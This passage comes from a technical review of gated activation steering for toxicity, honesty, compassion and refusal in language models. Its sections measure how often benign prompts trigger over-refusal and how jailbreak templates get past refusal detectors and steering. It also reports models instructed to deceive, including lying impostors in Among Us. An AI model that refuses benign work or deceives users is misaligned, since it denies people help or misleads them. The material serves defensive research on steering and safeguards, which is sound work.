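The cutoff in this example is 0.4, halfway between the two averages. The coordinate would exceed it on 66% of toxic text and 34% of non-toxic text, so on its own it is a poor detector. Many real coordinates may be worse. With 5,000 examples of each kind, the separability test accepts any coordinate with an area above 0.54 or below 0.46. A coordinate at that limit would on its own trigger steering on about 53% of toxic text and 47% of non-toxic text. Because the test guarantees only that some difference exists, keeping benign text unchanged still depends mainly on CAST or DSAS.

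GAPS assumes that half of the text is toxic. If the operator set that share to 1%, the cutoff in the example would rise from 0.4 to about 3.3, over five standard deviations above the toxic average, and GAPS would almost never change the coordinate. Assuming equal shares is easier to defend after a hard gate like CAST's has fired, because the text is then much more likely to be toxic than ordinary text.

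### Toxicity under a fixed capability budget

For the main test, Fereidouni and colleagues generated ten continuations of each of 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They steered at layer 15, tried a range of strengths and applied the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the table for DSAS. In this table, the MMLU score is the probability of the correct option, not accuracy.

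| Method | Toxic (%): Gemma | Toxic (%): Qwen | MMLU: Gemma | MMLU: Qwen | Perplexity: Gemma | Perplexity: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 | 0.586 | 0.539 | 16.06 | 13.43 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 0.570 | 0.550 | 15.88 | 14.00 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 0.573 | 0.545 | 15.76 | 13.80 |
| CAST + GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 | 0.569 | 0.546 | 15.70 | 14.02 |
| DSAS + GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 | 0.569 | 0.538 | 16.54 | 14.07 |

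Of 5,000 continuations on Gemma, 326 (6.52%) were toxic without steering, 176 (3.52%) with DSAS, and 24 (0.48%) with DSAS and GAPS together. Most of the improvement came from the check at each token, which reduced toxicity to 1.26% without the separability test. On Qwen with DSAS, the separability test raised toxicity slightly, from 1.86% to 2.32%.

Fereidouni and colleagues chose the cutoff of seven standard deviations by trying five values in the same setting that produced the 0.48% toxicity rate. This probably makes the method look only slightly better than it is, since the five values gave rates between 0.40% and 0.70%.

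The table omits unconditional steering, so it can't show how much gating gained under the budget, but the fronts include it. On both models, CAST and DSAS had lower perplexity than unconditional steering at the same toxicity, and GAPS matched or improved on both. On MMLU, gating had a clear advantage only with Gemma.

On Qwen, all the methods, including unconditional steering, did about equally well on MMLU over most of the toxicity range. At moderate strengths, unconditional steering scored slightly higher than the unsteered model. Over most of the range, then, gates had almost no lost accuracy to recover. At the highest strengths, MMLU fell steeply with unconditional steering, CAST and DSAS, and more slowly with GAPS, but an operator would have little reason to steer that hard. The evidence that token-level gates preserve knowledge of exam subjects therefore comes mainly from the other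 of the two models.

A second task also suggests that the results depend on the model and the measure. Fereidouni and colleagues steered the models away from seven everyday concepts, such as babies and churches. Adding GAPS to DSAS lowered mentions of the concept from 68% to 53% of the unsteered level on Gemma and from 66% to 59% on Qwen. This time, adding GAPS preserved more of Qwen's MMLU performance and barely changed Gemma's.

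### Fluency in the steered replies

A small rise in Wikipedia perplexity is evidence that the gate mostly leaves encyclopedia text alone, but replies written under strong steering could still be repetitive or incoherent. When a steered model predicts Wikipedia text, it is given the correct word after each prediction, so an error does not carry over, whereas in a reply it continues from its own words and one odd choice can lead to another.

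The measurement in *Right Token, Right Time* is more direct. Eshraghi and colleagues used a toxicity vector on 200 harmless instructions and measured the perplexity and repetition of the answers themselves. They also had GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each steered answer with an unsteered one.

Each gate had a budget, a target share of tokens to steer, so the gates differed only in which tokens they steered. The CFP gate steers the tokens whose activations point least towards non-toxic text. CLABS also uses roughly the last five tokens, so it steers more when a drift towards toxicity lasts than when it is brief. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B with a budget of half the tokens.

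| Tokens steered | Perplexity of answers | Share of repeated three-word sequences | Preferred to unsteered (GPT-5 mini / Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 0.09 | 43.2% / 44.9% |
| Random half | 30.2 | 0.04 | 50.1% / 52.3% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 0.02 | 57.1% / 56.4% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 0.01 | 56.2% / 55.6% |

Steering every token clearly damaged the answers. CFP and CLABS avoided most of that damage and reduced toxicity more than random steering did. In a separate test on toxic prompts with shorter continuations, CLABS lowered the toxicity score by 0.24 and random steering lowered it by 0.12, both with half the tokens steered.

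The preference scores of 55% to 57% are surprising, because a perfectly selective toxicity gate would leave answers to harmless instructions unchanged and score about 50%. The gates were therefore changing these answers, and the judges tended to prefer the changed versions. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so steering them away from the cruder web text in their training data may have made their answers more orderly. A chat model might not benefit in this way.

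Eshraghi and colleagues report that their gates fired at rates within 4 percentage points of the budget on the toxicity and emotion prompts. They give no rates for the harmless instructions, where any firing would be a false trigger. If the thresholds came from toxic prompts, CFP may have steered far fewer than half the tokens in the answers to these instructions, while the random gate still steered half. Part of CFP's advantage in fluency would then come from firing less often.

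Comparable figures are missing for DSAS and GAPS. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues plot a higher average gate output for 32 toxic sentences than for 32 non-toxic ones, but they give no average for Wikipedia or MMLU. Fereidouni and colleagues report no firing rates for the token gates or the coordinates. All their toxicity test prompts were toxic, so their results do not include replies to ordinary requests.

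A random gate with the same firing rate would be a useful comparison for any per-token method. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi and colleagues steered a random half of Llama 3.1 8B's tokens and kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering them all. A gate that fired at random on half of all prompts would keep only half the reduction, but a steered token also influences the tokens that follow it. A per-token hard gate could therefore beat unconditional steering just by steering less often, even if it detected nothing.

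### Benign text that looks toxic to a classifier

False triggers matter more on ordinary text that resembles toxic text than on Wikipedia. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". DSAS and GAPS both learned from RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels come from such a classifier, so their gates may well fire too often on the same kinds of text.

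Earlier methods of reducing toxicity had this problem. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxification raised perplexity much more on benign text that was in African American English or mentioned minority identities than on benign text in White-aligned English. The gap widened with stronger detoxification. Those methods did not use gated steering, but the same comparison would be a harder test of a toxicity gate than Wikipedia text.

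Classifier errors also make very low toxicity rates difficult to interpret. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier's high toxicity scores. Some of the 24 continuations that still counted as toxic with DSAS and GAPS on Gemma may have been harmless.

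## Steering towards honesty: when neutral text falls on the wrong side of the threshold

The text used to check the toxicity gates for lost capability probably didn't trigger them often. With honesty steering, ordinary text did trigger a gate, which severely reduced the model's capability. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares unconditional steering with two gated methods that use the same threshold but differ in how far they push a token that falls below it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the method with the larger push reduced capability about as much as unconditional steering.

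The paper first appeared in April 2026. A July revision used new honesty data, replaced the second model with Qwen3.6-27B and changed one of the main results, so the figures below are labelled by version where it matters.

### One boundary, three ways to steer

To find an honesty direction, Herbster and colleagues gave the model the same user prompts under two kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). One kind told it to be truthful and the other told it to deceive. They averaged the activations over each response and trained a logistic regression to separate the honest responses from the dishonest ones. The classifier's weights give a direction u of length 1, and its constant term gives a boundary m along that direction. A token's position is

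x = u · h,

and the classifier counts a token as dishonest if x is below m. The three methods change only this position and leave the rest of the activation alone.

- **Steer-With-Fixed-Coeff (SwFC)** is unconditional steering. It moves every token by αΔ, where Δ is the distance between the average honest response and the average dishonest one.
- **Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP)** moves tokens below m to a fixed target, s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest responses' positions.
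- **Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP)** moves tokens below m by 2α(m − x). At α = 1, each token lands at its mirror image on the honest side, and a larger α carries it further.

StTP and StMP are hard gates that act at each token, including prompt tokens in the main experiments. Neither needs a separate threshold search, because the classifier supplies the threshold. Relying on this threshold turned out to be a weakness, because the classifier had been trained only on honest and dishonest responses.

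### Restoring honesty and compassion

In the tests, Herbster and colleagues gave the model a malicious system prompt, either to deceive the user or to be cold towards someone in distress. A second language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion and, separately, for coherence. They tried every layer and several strengths, then chose the settings that restored the most honesty or compassion while keeping coherence to at least 90% of its level under a benign system prompt. The table gives the April results for Llama, from 40 test prompts per trait.

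| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign system prompt, unsteered | 92 | 94 | 80 | 94 |
| Malicious system prompt, unsteered | 11 | 91 | 30 | 88 |
| Malicious, unconditional steering | 88 | 94 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious, StTP | 84 | 90 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious, StMP | 84 | 93 | 71 | 95 |

All three methods recovered most of the lost honesty and compassion. On the revised honesty test, which was harder, honesty was about 23 under the malicious prompt and 93 under the benign one. StMP restored it to 62, and the other two methods to 75 and 77.

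Steering the prompt as well as the reply mattered most for the gated methods. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, honesty in the April version fell from 84 to 70 with StTP and from 84 to 76 with StMP, but only from 88 to 86 with unconditional steering (each at its own best layer and strength). They suggest that steering the prompt's activations weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer.

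### Ordinary questions on the dishonest side

Herbster and colleagues used MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers to measure how well steering preserves performance on benign tasks. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions that a language model marks out of 10. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers with those of the unsteered model, so a win rate of 50% means no loss.

The table below gives the revised results for honesty steering on Llama. MASK is a separate honesty test, discussed later. The win rates and MASK scores come from the same researchers' post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*.

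| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU loss | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% | – | 53.6% |
| Unconditional steering | about 9% | about 13 points | 77.1% |
| StTP | about 9% | about 16 points | 81.2% |
| StMP | about 42% | close to none | 75.5% |

Despite its gate, StTP did no better than unconditional steering on this test. According to the post, activations from ordinary task prompts lay near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP made "a large edit they never needed" by moving them to the honest target.

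Neutral text could fall on the wrong side of the threshold because the classifier was trained only to separate honest responses from lies, which does not determine where a third group falls. The honest training responses mostly corrected a false belief or questioned a weak claim. An answer to an arithmetic problem does neither, so there is no particular reason to expect it to resemble those responses more than it resembles the lies. Herbster and colleagues also trained the classifier on averages over whole responses but applied it to single tokens, which vary more. If neutral tokens were spread evenly around the boundary, the gate would fire on half of them. The post does not give the actual share.

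The problem depended on the behaviour being steered. StTP preserved Llama's capability under compassion steering and in a third test, in which the system prompt told the model to insult people. In that test, StTP raised Llama's non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 83.1, and the AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 44% and 51% at every strength. At α = 3, unconditional steering reached a similar non-toxicity score, 85.0, but its win rate was 6%. (Herbster and colleagues measured toxicity at layer 26 and win rates at layer 29, so these pairs of figures don't describe exactly the same steered model.) Ordinary answers are rarely insulting or cold, so they are probably far from those two boundaries.

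The loss also depended on the model and the training data. On Qwen3.6-27B, StTP under honesty steering stayed within about 0.6 points of the unsteered MMLU score. On Llama, the April version found no such loss, and StTP's win rate was near or above 50% for both traits. Between versions, the number of honesty training scenarios fell from 90 to 50 and StTP's strength rose from 24 to 36. Either change could explain the difference. An operator who tested the first boundary and then retrained it on seemingly better data could have lost most of the model's usefulness without noticing.

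The coherence check would not have caught this. Herbster and colleagues chose their settings on prompts where the model was supposed to be steered, and the steered replies were fluent, so every setting in the table passed. Choosing the operating point has to include a benign test, which they ran only afterwards.

### The size of the push

StTP and StMP use the same boundary, so at the same layer they fire on the same activations. One therefore lost much more than the other because of what happens after the gate fires, not because of the false trigger rate.

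Suppose the boundary is at 0 and StTP's target is at 2.5. A neutral token at −0.1 is barely on the wrong side. StTP moves it to the target, a shift of 2.6. StMP at α = 1 moves it to 0.1, a shift of 0.2. The table adds other tokens and a column for StMP at α = 4, the strength Herbster and colleagues used in the revised honesty test.

| Token's position | Shift under StTP | Shift under StMP, α = 1 | Shift under StMP, α = 4 |
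|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| −2.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

StTP's push jumps from zero to 2.5 when a token crosses the boundary, while StMP's starts at zero and grows with distance from it. This makes StMP more like the soft gates in DSAS than a switch. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) also adjusts steering strength to each input, to keep the text plausible.

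In the formula for benign loss, f × L, the two methods have the same false trigger rate f but a different L. If 40% of neutral tokens were at −0.1, StTP would push neutral text by an average of 1.04 per token and StMP at α = 1 by 0.08, a thirteenfold difference. Published false trigger rates are therefore enough to compare two gates only if both gates push equally hard.

StMP's advantage holds only close to the boundary. Its push is smaller than StTP's when the token's distance below the boundary is less than

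(s − m) / (2α − 1).

With the target at 2.5, that distance is 2.5 at α = 1 but only 0.36 at α = 4. Beyond it, StMP pushes harder. In the real experiment, StTP's target was much further out, at 36 standard deviations above the honest average, so StMP's safe range would have been wider than in the example. (The standard deviations are of averages over whole responses, so 36 is less extreme than it sounds.) But if neutral text had fallen far into the dishonest side, StMP would have damaged it badly too.

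Of the three methods, unconditional steering pushes tokens needlessly the furthest. At α = 4, the strength used on Llama, it moves every token by four times the distance between the average honest and dishonest responses, including those that were already honest. Herbster and colleagues note that a uniform strength has to be high enough for the worst tokens, so it pushes the good ones far past the honest range.

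StMP also restored less honesty, at 62 compared with 75 and 77, which may partly explain its smaller side effects. On MASK, though, it scored only 1.6 points lower than unconditional steering, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 42%, compared with 9% for unconditional steering. Slightly weakening unconditional steering seems unlikely to raise its win rate that much, since its win rate under toxicity steering was only 37% even at α = 1, the weakest setting tested.

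The other remedy is to lower the threshold, m. Muhamed and colleagues set theirs from benign text, and an operator could do the same here by lowering m until few neutral tokens fell below it, though this would cause more misses. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* lists the choice of m as an open question and expresses hope for a method that needs no neutral data, which seems optimistic given that the failure came from leaving neutral text out. The paper gives a probability of about 80% that this kind of gating substantially reduces lost capability, but only about 40% that it is safe to leave on all the time without calibrating the threshold and layer for each deployment.

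### Repetition over a long conversation

Damage can build up over a conversation without showing in a single reply. Herbster and colleagues therefore ran conversations between two copies of the model, a steered assistant with a malicious system prompt and an unsteered copy playing the user. The honesty conversations had five turns, each with a new false claim for the assistant to correct, and the compassion conversations had ten turns with a distressed user. The April version included 20 conversations of each kind. They counted a sentence as reused if it was very similar in meaning to one from an earlier turn.

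In the honesty conversations on Llama, all three methods reached a score of about 70 by the last turn, compared with less than 8 without steering. The model reused about 35% of sentences under unconditional steering, more than under either gated method.

The compassion conversations separated the methods further:

| Method | Sentences reused by the last turn | Compassion, first to last turn |
|---|---|---|
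| Benign system prompt, unsteered | about 45% | 80 to 75 |
| Unconditional steering | about 85% | 79 to 75 |
| StTP | about 60% | 75 to 75 |
| StMP | about 40% | 70 to 55 |

Some repetition is normal in a long conversation about one person's troubles, as the first row shows. With unconditional steering, nearly every sentence by the end was a variation on an earlier one, and coherence had fallen from 90 to 70. It stayed above 85 with the gated methods. One likely reason is that each steered reply becomes part of the context for the next. After several warm paragraphs, the assistant's activations already lean towards compassion. Unconditional steering pushes them further towards the same stock phrases, whereas a gate can stay off for those tokens.

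StMP's compassion score fell by 15 points over the same ten turns, so its low repetition may partly reflect less effective steering. StTP repeated itself more but kept its compassion score steady. On this evidence, StTP was the better choice for long conversations about feelings, even though it was a poor one for honesty.

### Honesty outside the training set

MASK is a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by pressing a model to contradict what it believes. Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty vector on it without retraining. As the earlier table shows, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with StTP and 75.5% with StMP. Qwen3.6-27B's score rose from 63.2% to 78.4% with StTP and 76.0% with StMP, and unconditional steering did about as well, at 78.8%.

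MASK has no benign prompts on which unnecessary steering could do visible harm, so its scores measure honesty but not selectivity. StTP has the best MASK score on Llama but also the largest MMLU loss, so a reader who saw only MASK would pick the method that did the most damage to ordinary answers. The gains in the April version were also uneven across types of pressure. Unconditional steering doubled honesty on requests for disinformation, from 39% to 78%, but steering raised it only from 36% to 41% on questions about statistics.

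The same difficulty affects a more striking result from Among Us, a game in which two hidden impostors have to lie to the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate on Llama from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* leaves unconditional steering out of this test, on the grounds that it would make the impostors play badly and not just honestly. But StTP's AlpacaEval win rate on this model was as low as that of unconditional steering, so the 95% may also reflect bad play. StMP's 80% is better evidence that honesty made the impostors lose.

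### Detecting a falsehood too late

StTP and StMP can change only what the model writes after the gate fires. If the gate first fires at the thirtieth token, after the model has given a wrong date, the wrong date stays. This would be a success in a count of inputs on which the gate fired, but it is a miss for the reader.

In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried to repair such answers by deleting the last few tokens and generating them again. They argue that steering towards honesty requires a detector that checks the answer, because one can seldom tell from a question whether the model will get it wrong. When they applied their truthfulness classifier to the questions in TruthfulQA, most of its probabilities fell between 0.3 and 0.5. CAST, which uses the prompt to decide whether to steer, raised the share of truthful answers only from 66.83% to 67.69%.

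Their method, FASB, works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

1. Train a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the 24 most accurate. Each probe's weights also serve as that head's steering vector.
2. Generate the answer normally. After each token, from the tenth onwards, average the 24 probes' estimates of the probability p that the answer is going wrong.
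3. If p exceeds a threshold, delete the last ten tokens.
4. Write them again, and everything after them, with steering of strength αp.

After the first detection, steering stays on until the end of the answer. The method uses ten extra tokens. A service that shows text as the model generates it would also have to hold back the latest ten tokens, or the user would see words disappear.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can avoid every falsehood by saying nothing. At α = 100, for instance, 97.83% of answers were truthful but 18.51% were informative. The table compares versions of the method.

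| Version | Truthful × informative (%) |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.50 |
| Steer every answer at a fixed strength | 76.11 |
| Decide from the question alone | 72.55 |
| Monitor the answer, no backtracking | 62.11 |
| Monitor, go back ten tokens (full method) | 80.56 |
| The same, with fixed strength once triggered | 82.08 |
| Monitor, go back to the beginning | 81.60 |
| Finish the answer, check it, then start again | 81.96 |

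Backtracking accounts for 18 points, and the distance it goes back matters less. Checking the finished answer works slightly better than checking along the way, but roughly doubles the computation for each answer that fails. Scaling the steering strength to p did not help on this measure, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 42.96% to 48.71%.

#### A high firing rate with little effect

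The effect of lateness is clearest when the threshold changes. Cheng and colleagues counted how many answers set off the detector, and where.

| Threshold | Answers that triggered steering | Of these, in the first ten tokens | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 407 | 304 | 93.88 | 85.81 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 166 | 90.94 | 86.17 |
| 0.6 | 352 | 21 | 75.15 | 84.21 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the number of firings by only 12%, but most of the gain in truthfulness disappeared. At 0.6, the detector fired after the twentieth token in 222 of the 352 answers, and going back ten tokens left the beginning of those answers unchanged. In the main text, Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor result at 0.6 to excessive intervention. In the appendix, they say that high thresholds leave many answers unsteered, which fits the formula and the counts better. Here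 a higher threshold causes both misses and late firings, but recall measures only the misses.

The counts also cast doubt on whether the method steers only when necessary. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and Cheng and colleagues used cross-validation over two runs, so each test half probably had about 408. If the counts come from one half, the detector fired on nearly every answer at a threshold of 0.4, although about two thirds of the unsteered model's answers were already truthful. This is likely with a detector that checks every token and fires if its score exceeds the threshold even once. With the threshold at 0, where steering is certain, the main score was 78.16%, only 2.4 points below the full method. Most of the improvement over the unsteered model therefore seems to come from steering early and at a suitable strength, and little of it from the gate.

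Another problem is that the unsteered score is probably too high a baseline for these runs. At a threshold of 0.9 the detector should rarely fire, so truthfulness and informativeness should both be close to their unsteered levels. Truthfulness was, at 65.04%, but informativeness was 84.35%, compared with 99.51% without steering. Informativeness was also 84.35% with the threshold at 0.4 and the strength cut to 2, which is almost no steering. Something other than steering, perhaps a difference in prompts or generation settings, probably made answers less informative in all of these runs. The appropriate baseline would then be about 55%, not 66.50%. Cheng and colleagues conclude from their ablation that steering without backtracking is worse than not steering. Against the lower baseline it would be a small improvement, though still far short of what backtracking achieves.

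## Steering compared with a fixed refusal behind the same detector

When the goal is refusal, a system can return a stock message, such as "I can't help with that", instead of steering whenever the detector fires. This fixed refusal is simpler because it doesn't need a steering vector, a steering strength or a choice of layers. In September 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan put steering and a fixed refusal behind the same detector, so that any difference would come from what happened after it fired. They found almost no difference between the two.

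### The probe and the push

Bosco and Srinivasan's main model was Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. It carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token, rather than using attention. Each layer still adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so steering works much as it does in other language models. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether refusal directions exist in such models, and they report the comparison with a fixed refusal in an appendix.

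The gate makes one decision per prompt:

1. Average the activations at one layer over the prompt (up to 128 tokens) and standardise each coordinate.
2. Feed the result to a linear probe, a logistic regression trained on harmful and benign prompts, which gives a probability of harm p.
3. If p is above 0.5, add the refusal vector u, at strength α, to the outputs of eight layers throughout the answer. Otherwise, run the model unchanged.

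The vector u is the usual difference between means, scaled to length 1, and differs from the probe's weights. Bosco and Srinivasan set α to 4, the strongest setting that left the text coherent, and generated answers of up to 64 tokens.

### What the detector adds to the push

The tests of the gate used harmful prompts modified by three types of jailbreak, with 200 prompts for each type. Attack success is the share of replies that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged to give harmful help. The test for over-refusal used prompts from XSTest that sound alarming but are safe.

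| Falcon-Mamba 7B (%) | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 98.0 | 81.5 | 87.0 | 12.0 |
| Unconditional steering | 5.0 | 30.0 | 16.5 | 86.0 |
| Gated steering | 5.0 | 30.0 | 16.5 | 12.0 |
| CAST-style baseline | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |

Gated and unconditional steering reduced attack success equally, as the propagation formula predicts for a detector that misses nothing. The gate also prevented all the over-refusal that unconditional steering added, including on two ordinary transformer models. Under unconditional steering, Llama 3.1 8B refused 87% of the benign prompts and Mistral 7B refused 69%. With the gate, they refused 10% and 11%, the same as without steering.

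This is strong evidence that a gate is better than unconditional steering, at least on prompts like those the detector was trained on. But the gate avoided over-refusal because the detector never fired on these prompts, so a fixed refusal behind the same detector would have avoided it too.

### The same detector with a stock reply

To tell the two methods apart, Bosco and Srinivasan needed benign prompts that set off the detector. They used the hard subset of OR-Bench, where the detector fired on 21% of prompts. The unsteered model already refused 32.5% of the subset. The fixed refusal raised this to 47.5%, and steering raised it to 46.3%.

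Both totals follow from the detector's errors and the model's own refusals. A fixed refusal rejects every flagged prompt, which accounts for 21 points. The other 26.5 points must be prompts that the detector left alone and the model refused anyway. Steering leaves those 26.5 points unchanged and refuses 94% of the flagged prompts:

fixed refusal = 21 + 26.5 = 47.5%

steering = 0.94 × 21 + 26.5 ≈ 46.2%.

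Rounding explains the last tenth of a point. In fact, all the published percentages fit a set of 80 prompts:

| Refusals | 17 flagged prompts | 63 unflagged prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5 | 21 | 26 (32.5%) |
| Fixed refusal | 17 | 21 | 38 (47.5%) |
| Steering | 16 | 21 | 37 (46.3%) |

If that was the sample, the methods differ by only one prompt. The unsteered model would have answered 12 of the 17 flagged prompts. The fixed refusal lost all 12 answers, and steering lost 11.

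Even that one prompt is doubtful, because of how Bosco and Srinivasan counted refusals. In their main results, the unsteered model over-refused 12.0% of safe XSTest prompts, but in the comparison with a fixed refusal the figure is 2.0%. According to the appendix, the comparison used a lexical check, which looks for refusal phrases near the start of a reply, rather than the "judged headline number", so the 12.0% presumably comes from a judge that read whole replies. A lexical check would be expected to give the lower figure. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a keyword check with an independent judge on 160 replies and found that the keywords missed soft refusals, which decline without using a stock phrase. The lexical check always recognises a canned message, but it can miss a refusal that the steered model words in its own way. It may have missed such a refusal on the one flagged prompt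 that steering was counted as not refusing.

The OR-Bench totals also use the lexical check, so a judge might have scored all three higher. The comparison between the two methods should still hold, since they share the 63 unflagged prompts and differ only on the 17 flagged ones.

### Where the fixed refusal would do better

In the same comparison, both methods cut attack success from 100% to 0% when answers were short. When Bosco and Srinivasan let the model write up to 256 tokens, attack success with the gate rose to 17.5% under attack A and 55.0% under attack B, and only 10.5% and 23.5% of the replies, respectively, were coherent. No other strength worked. At α = 2 or below, the text stayed coherent but the attacks succeeded about as often as without steering. At higher strengths, the text became incoherent.

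The detector reads only the prompt, so a fixed refusal would have worked as well at an answer length of 256 tokens as at 64. Many ordinary answers are longer than 64 tokens, so this matters more for a deployed system than the near-tie on OR-Bench.

A fixed refusal would probably also have done better than steering on attacks B and C in the main test. Gated and unconditional steering had identical attack success there, which suggests that the detector caught every harmful prompt and the remaining failures came from the steering vector. Under attack B, 169 of 200 steered replies opened with a disclaimer, but some then helped anyway, whereas a fixed refusal would have ended there.

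Mistral 7B is a clearer case because Bosco and Srinivasan state that the detector fired on every harmful prompt. Yet steering raised attack success from 63.5% to 78.0% under attack B and lowered it only from 96.5% to 81.5% under attack C. A fixed refusal triggered by the same detector would have reduced both rates to zero.

Neither method helps when the detector misses a harmful prompt. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the detector fired on every harmful prompt in its plain form, but on none of them when one published type of jailbreak was used. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the detector limits both methods, and they present their gate as a way to locate refusal inside a model rather than as the best defence to deploy.

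### Correct firings that produced broken text

The CAST-style baseline failed more completely. Attack success was 100% under all three attacks, higher than with no defence, even though the baseline's detection was excellent. It used the same detector and layers as the gate, so it fired on the same prompts, and its over-refusal was also 12.0%.

When the detector fired, steering turned the answer into repetitive text, and only 9.5% of the replies to harmful prompts passed a coherence check. Llama Guard scored the rest as compliant, but they were neither refusals nor usable instructions, and the model had not become more willing to help. Such incoherent replies are safer than harmful help but worse than refusals.

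Automatic scoring of strongly steered text can mislead in two ways. On harmful prompts, it can count broken text as a successful attack, which makes steering look more dangerous than it is. On benign prompts, a keyword check finds no refusal phrase in broken text, so over-refusal seems to fall. In *Look Before You Steer*, agreement between the keyword check and the judge dropped to 60% at one high strength and 50% at the highest. Bosco and Srinivasan saw both effects when they raised their gate's strength above 4, so they report only one operating point.

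They traced the collapse to the vector. CAST computes its refusal vector from the residual stream, which contains the accumulated output of all earlier layers, while their gate computes it from the output each layer adds. In a control experiment, they kept the size of the added vector constant and varied its source and where they inserted it.

| Vector computed from | Vector added to | Attack success (%), Falcon-Mamba | Attack success (%), Mistral |
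|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | Layer output | 6 | 15 |
| Layer output | Residual stream | 6 | 23 |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100 | 48 |

Where they added the vector made no difference on Falcon-Mamba and little on Mistral. Where it came from mattered a great deal.

This kind of steering can also perform better than the baseline's 100% attack success. With the strength halved to 2, attack success under attack A fell to 41.0%, still much worse than the gate's 5.0%, while over-refusal stayed at 12.0%. Lee and colleagues also chose CAST's steering layers by hand for each model, whereas this baseline used layers that Bosco and Srinivasan had selected for their own method.

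Other experiments have also found that being able to detect a behaviour does not guarantee being able to change it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, people and events. A linear probe on the model's activations separated the two perfectly from the fifth layer onwards. But adding the difference between the mean activations for invented and real items as a steering vector made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. Steering with a second detecting direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%. This second direction was almost at right angles to the direction that promotes refusal. Rotating it 15 degrees towards that direction made the model refuse 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of questions about plausible-sounding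 ones, while it wrongly refused 1.8% of questions about real items.

The gap isn't limited to invented facts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, with the side effect on neutral text held equal. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between means than the best direction for detection was. Bosco and Srinivasan are therefore sensible to use one direction for the probe and another for the push, but this doesn't guarantee that the push works. An operator has to test the vector on prompts where the detector fires, which a fixed refusal doesn't require.

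### Why the exam scores could not change

Falcon-Mamba scored 47.8% on MMLU and 29.7% on TruthfulQA, with and without the gate, because the detector never fired on either test. A fixed refusal behind the same detector would have produced the same scores. On benign prompts, steering can only do better than a fixed refusal when the detector fires, as it did on a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts.

A detector that never fires on two benchmarks may still fire on other subjects. *ALTSTEER* reruns CAST on Llama 3.1 8B, using CAST's own grid search to choose the detector's layer and threshold. The detector flagged many ordinary mathematics questions as harmful. Accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on GSM8K and from 31.8% to 1.4% on a set of competition problems. A fixed refusal behind the same detector would have ruined these scores too. Compliance with safe XSTest prompts fell only from 93.6% to 87.6%,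 and in *PatchBench*, with different settings, CAST barely changed the same model's MMLU score, so neither XSTest nor MMLU reliably detects this kind of failure.

### Benign prompts in attack-style templates

Bosco and Srinivasan found another kind of false trigger that their main test could not show. In that test, all of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones came inside a jailbreak template, so a detector could score perfectly by reacting to the template alone. When they put benign prompts in the same kind of template, the Falcon-Mamba detector fired on 78% of them.

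They fixed this with hard negatives, benign examples that closely resemble the target and are correctly labelled in training. After they added benign prompts in templates to the training data, the detector fired on none of the benign templated prompts tested and still caught every harmful prompt, with or without a template. They repeated the test on other models, with 100 prompts of each kind.

| Model and location of the probe | Firing on benign prompts in templates, before (%) | After hard negatives (%) |
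|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 78 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 0 |
| RWKV-6 | 0 | 0 |
| Zamba2 7B, attention output | 100 | 0 |
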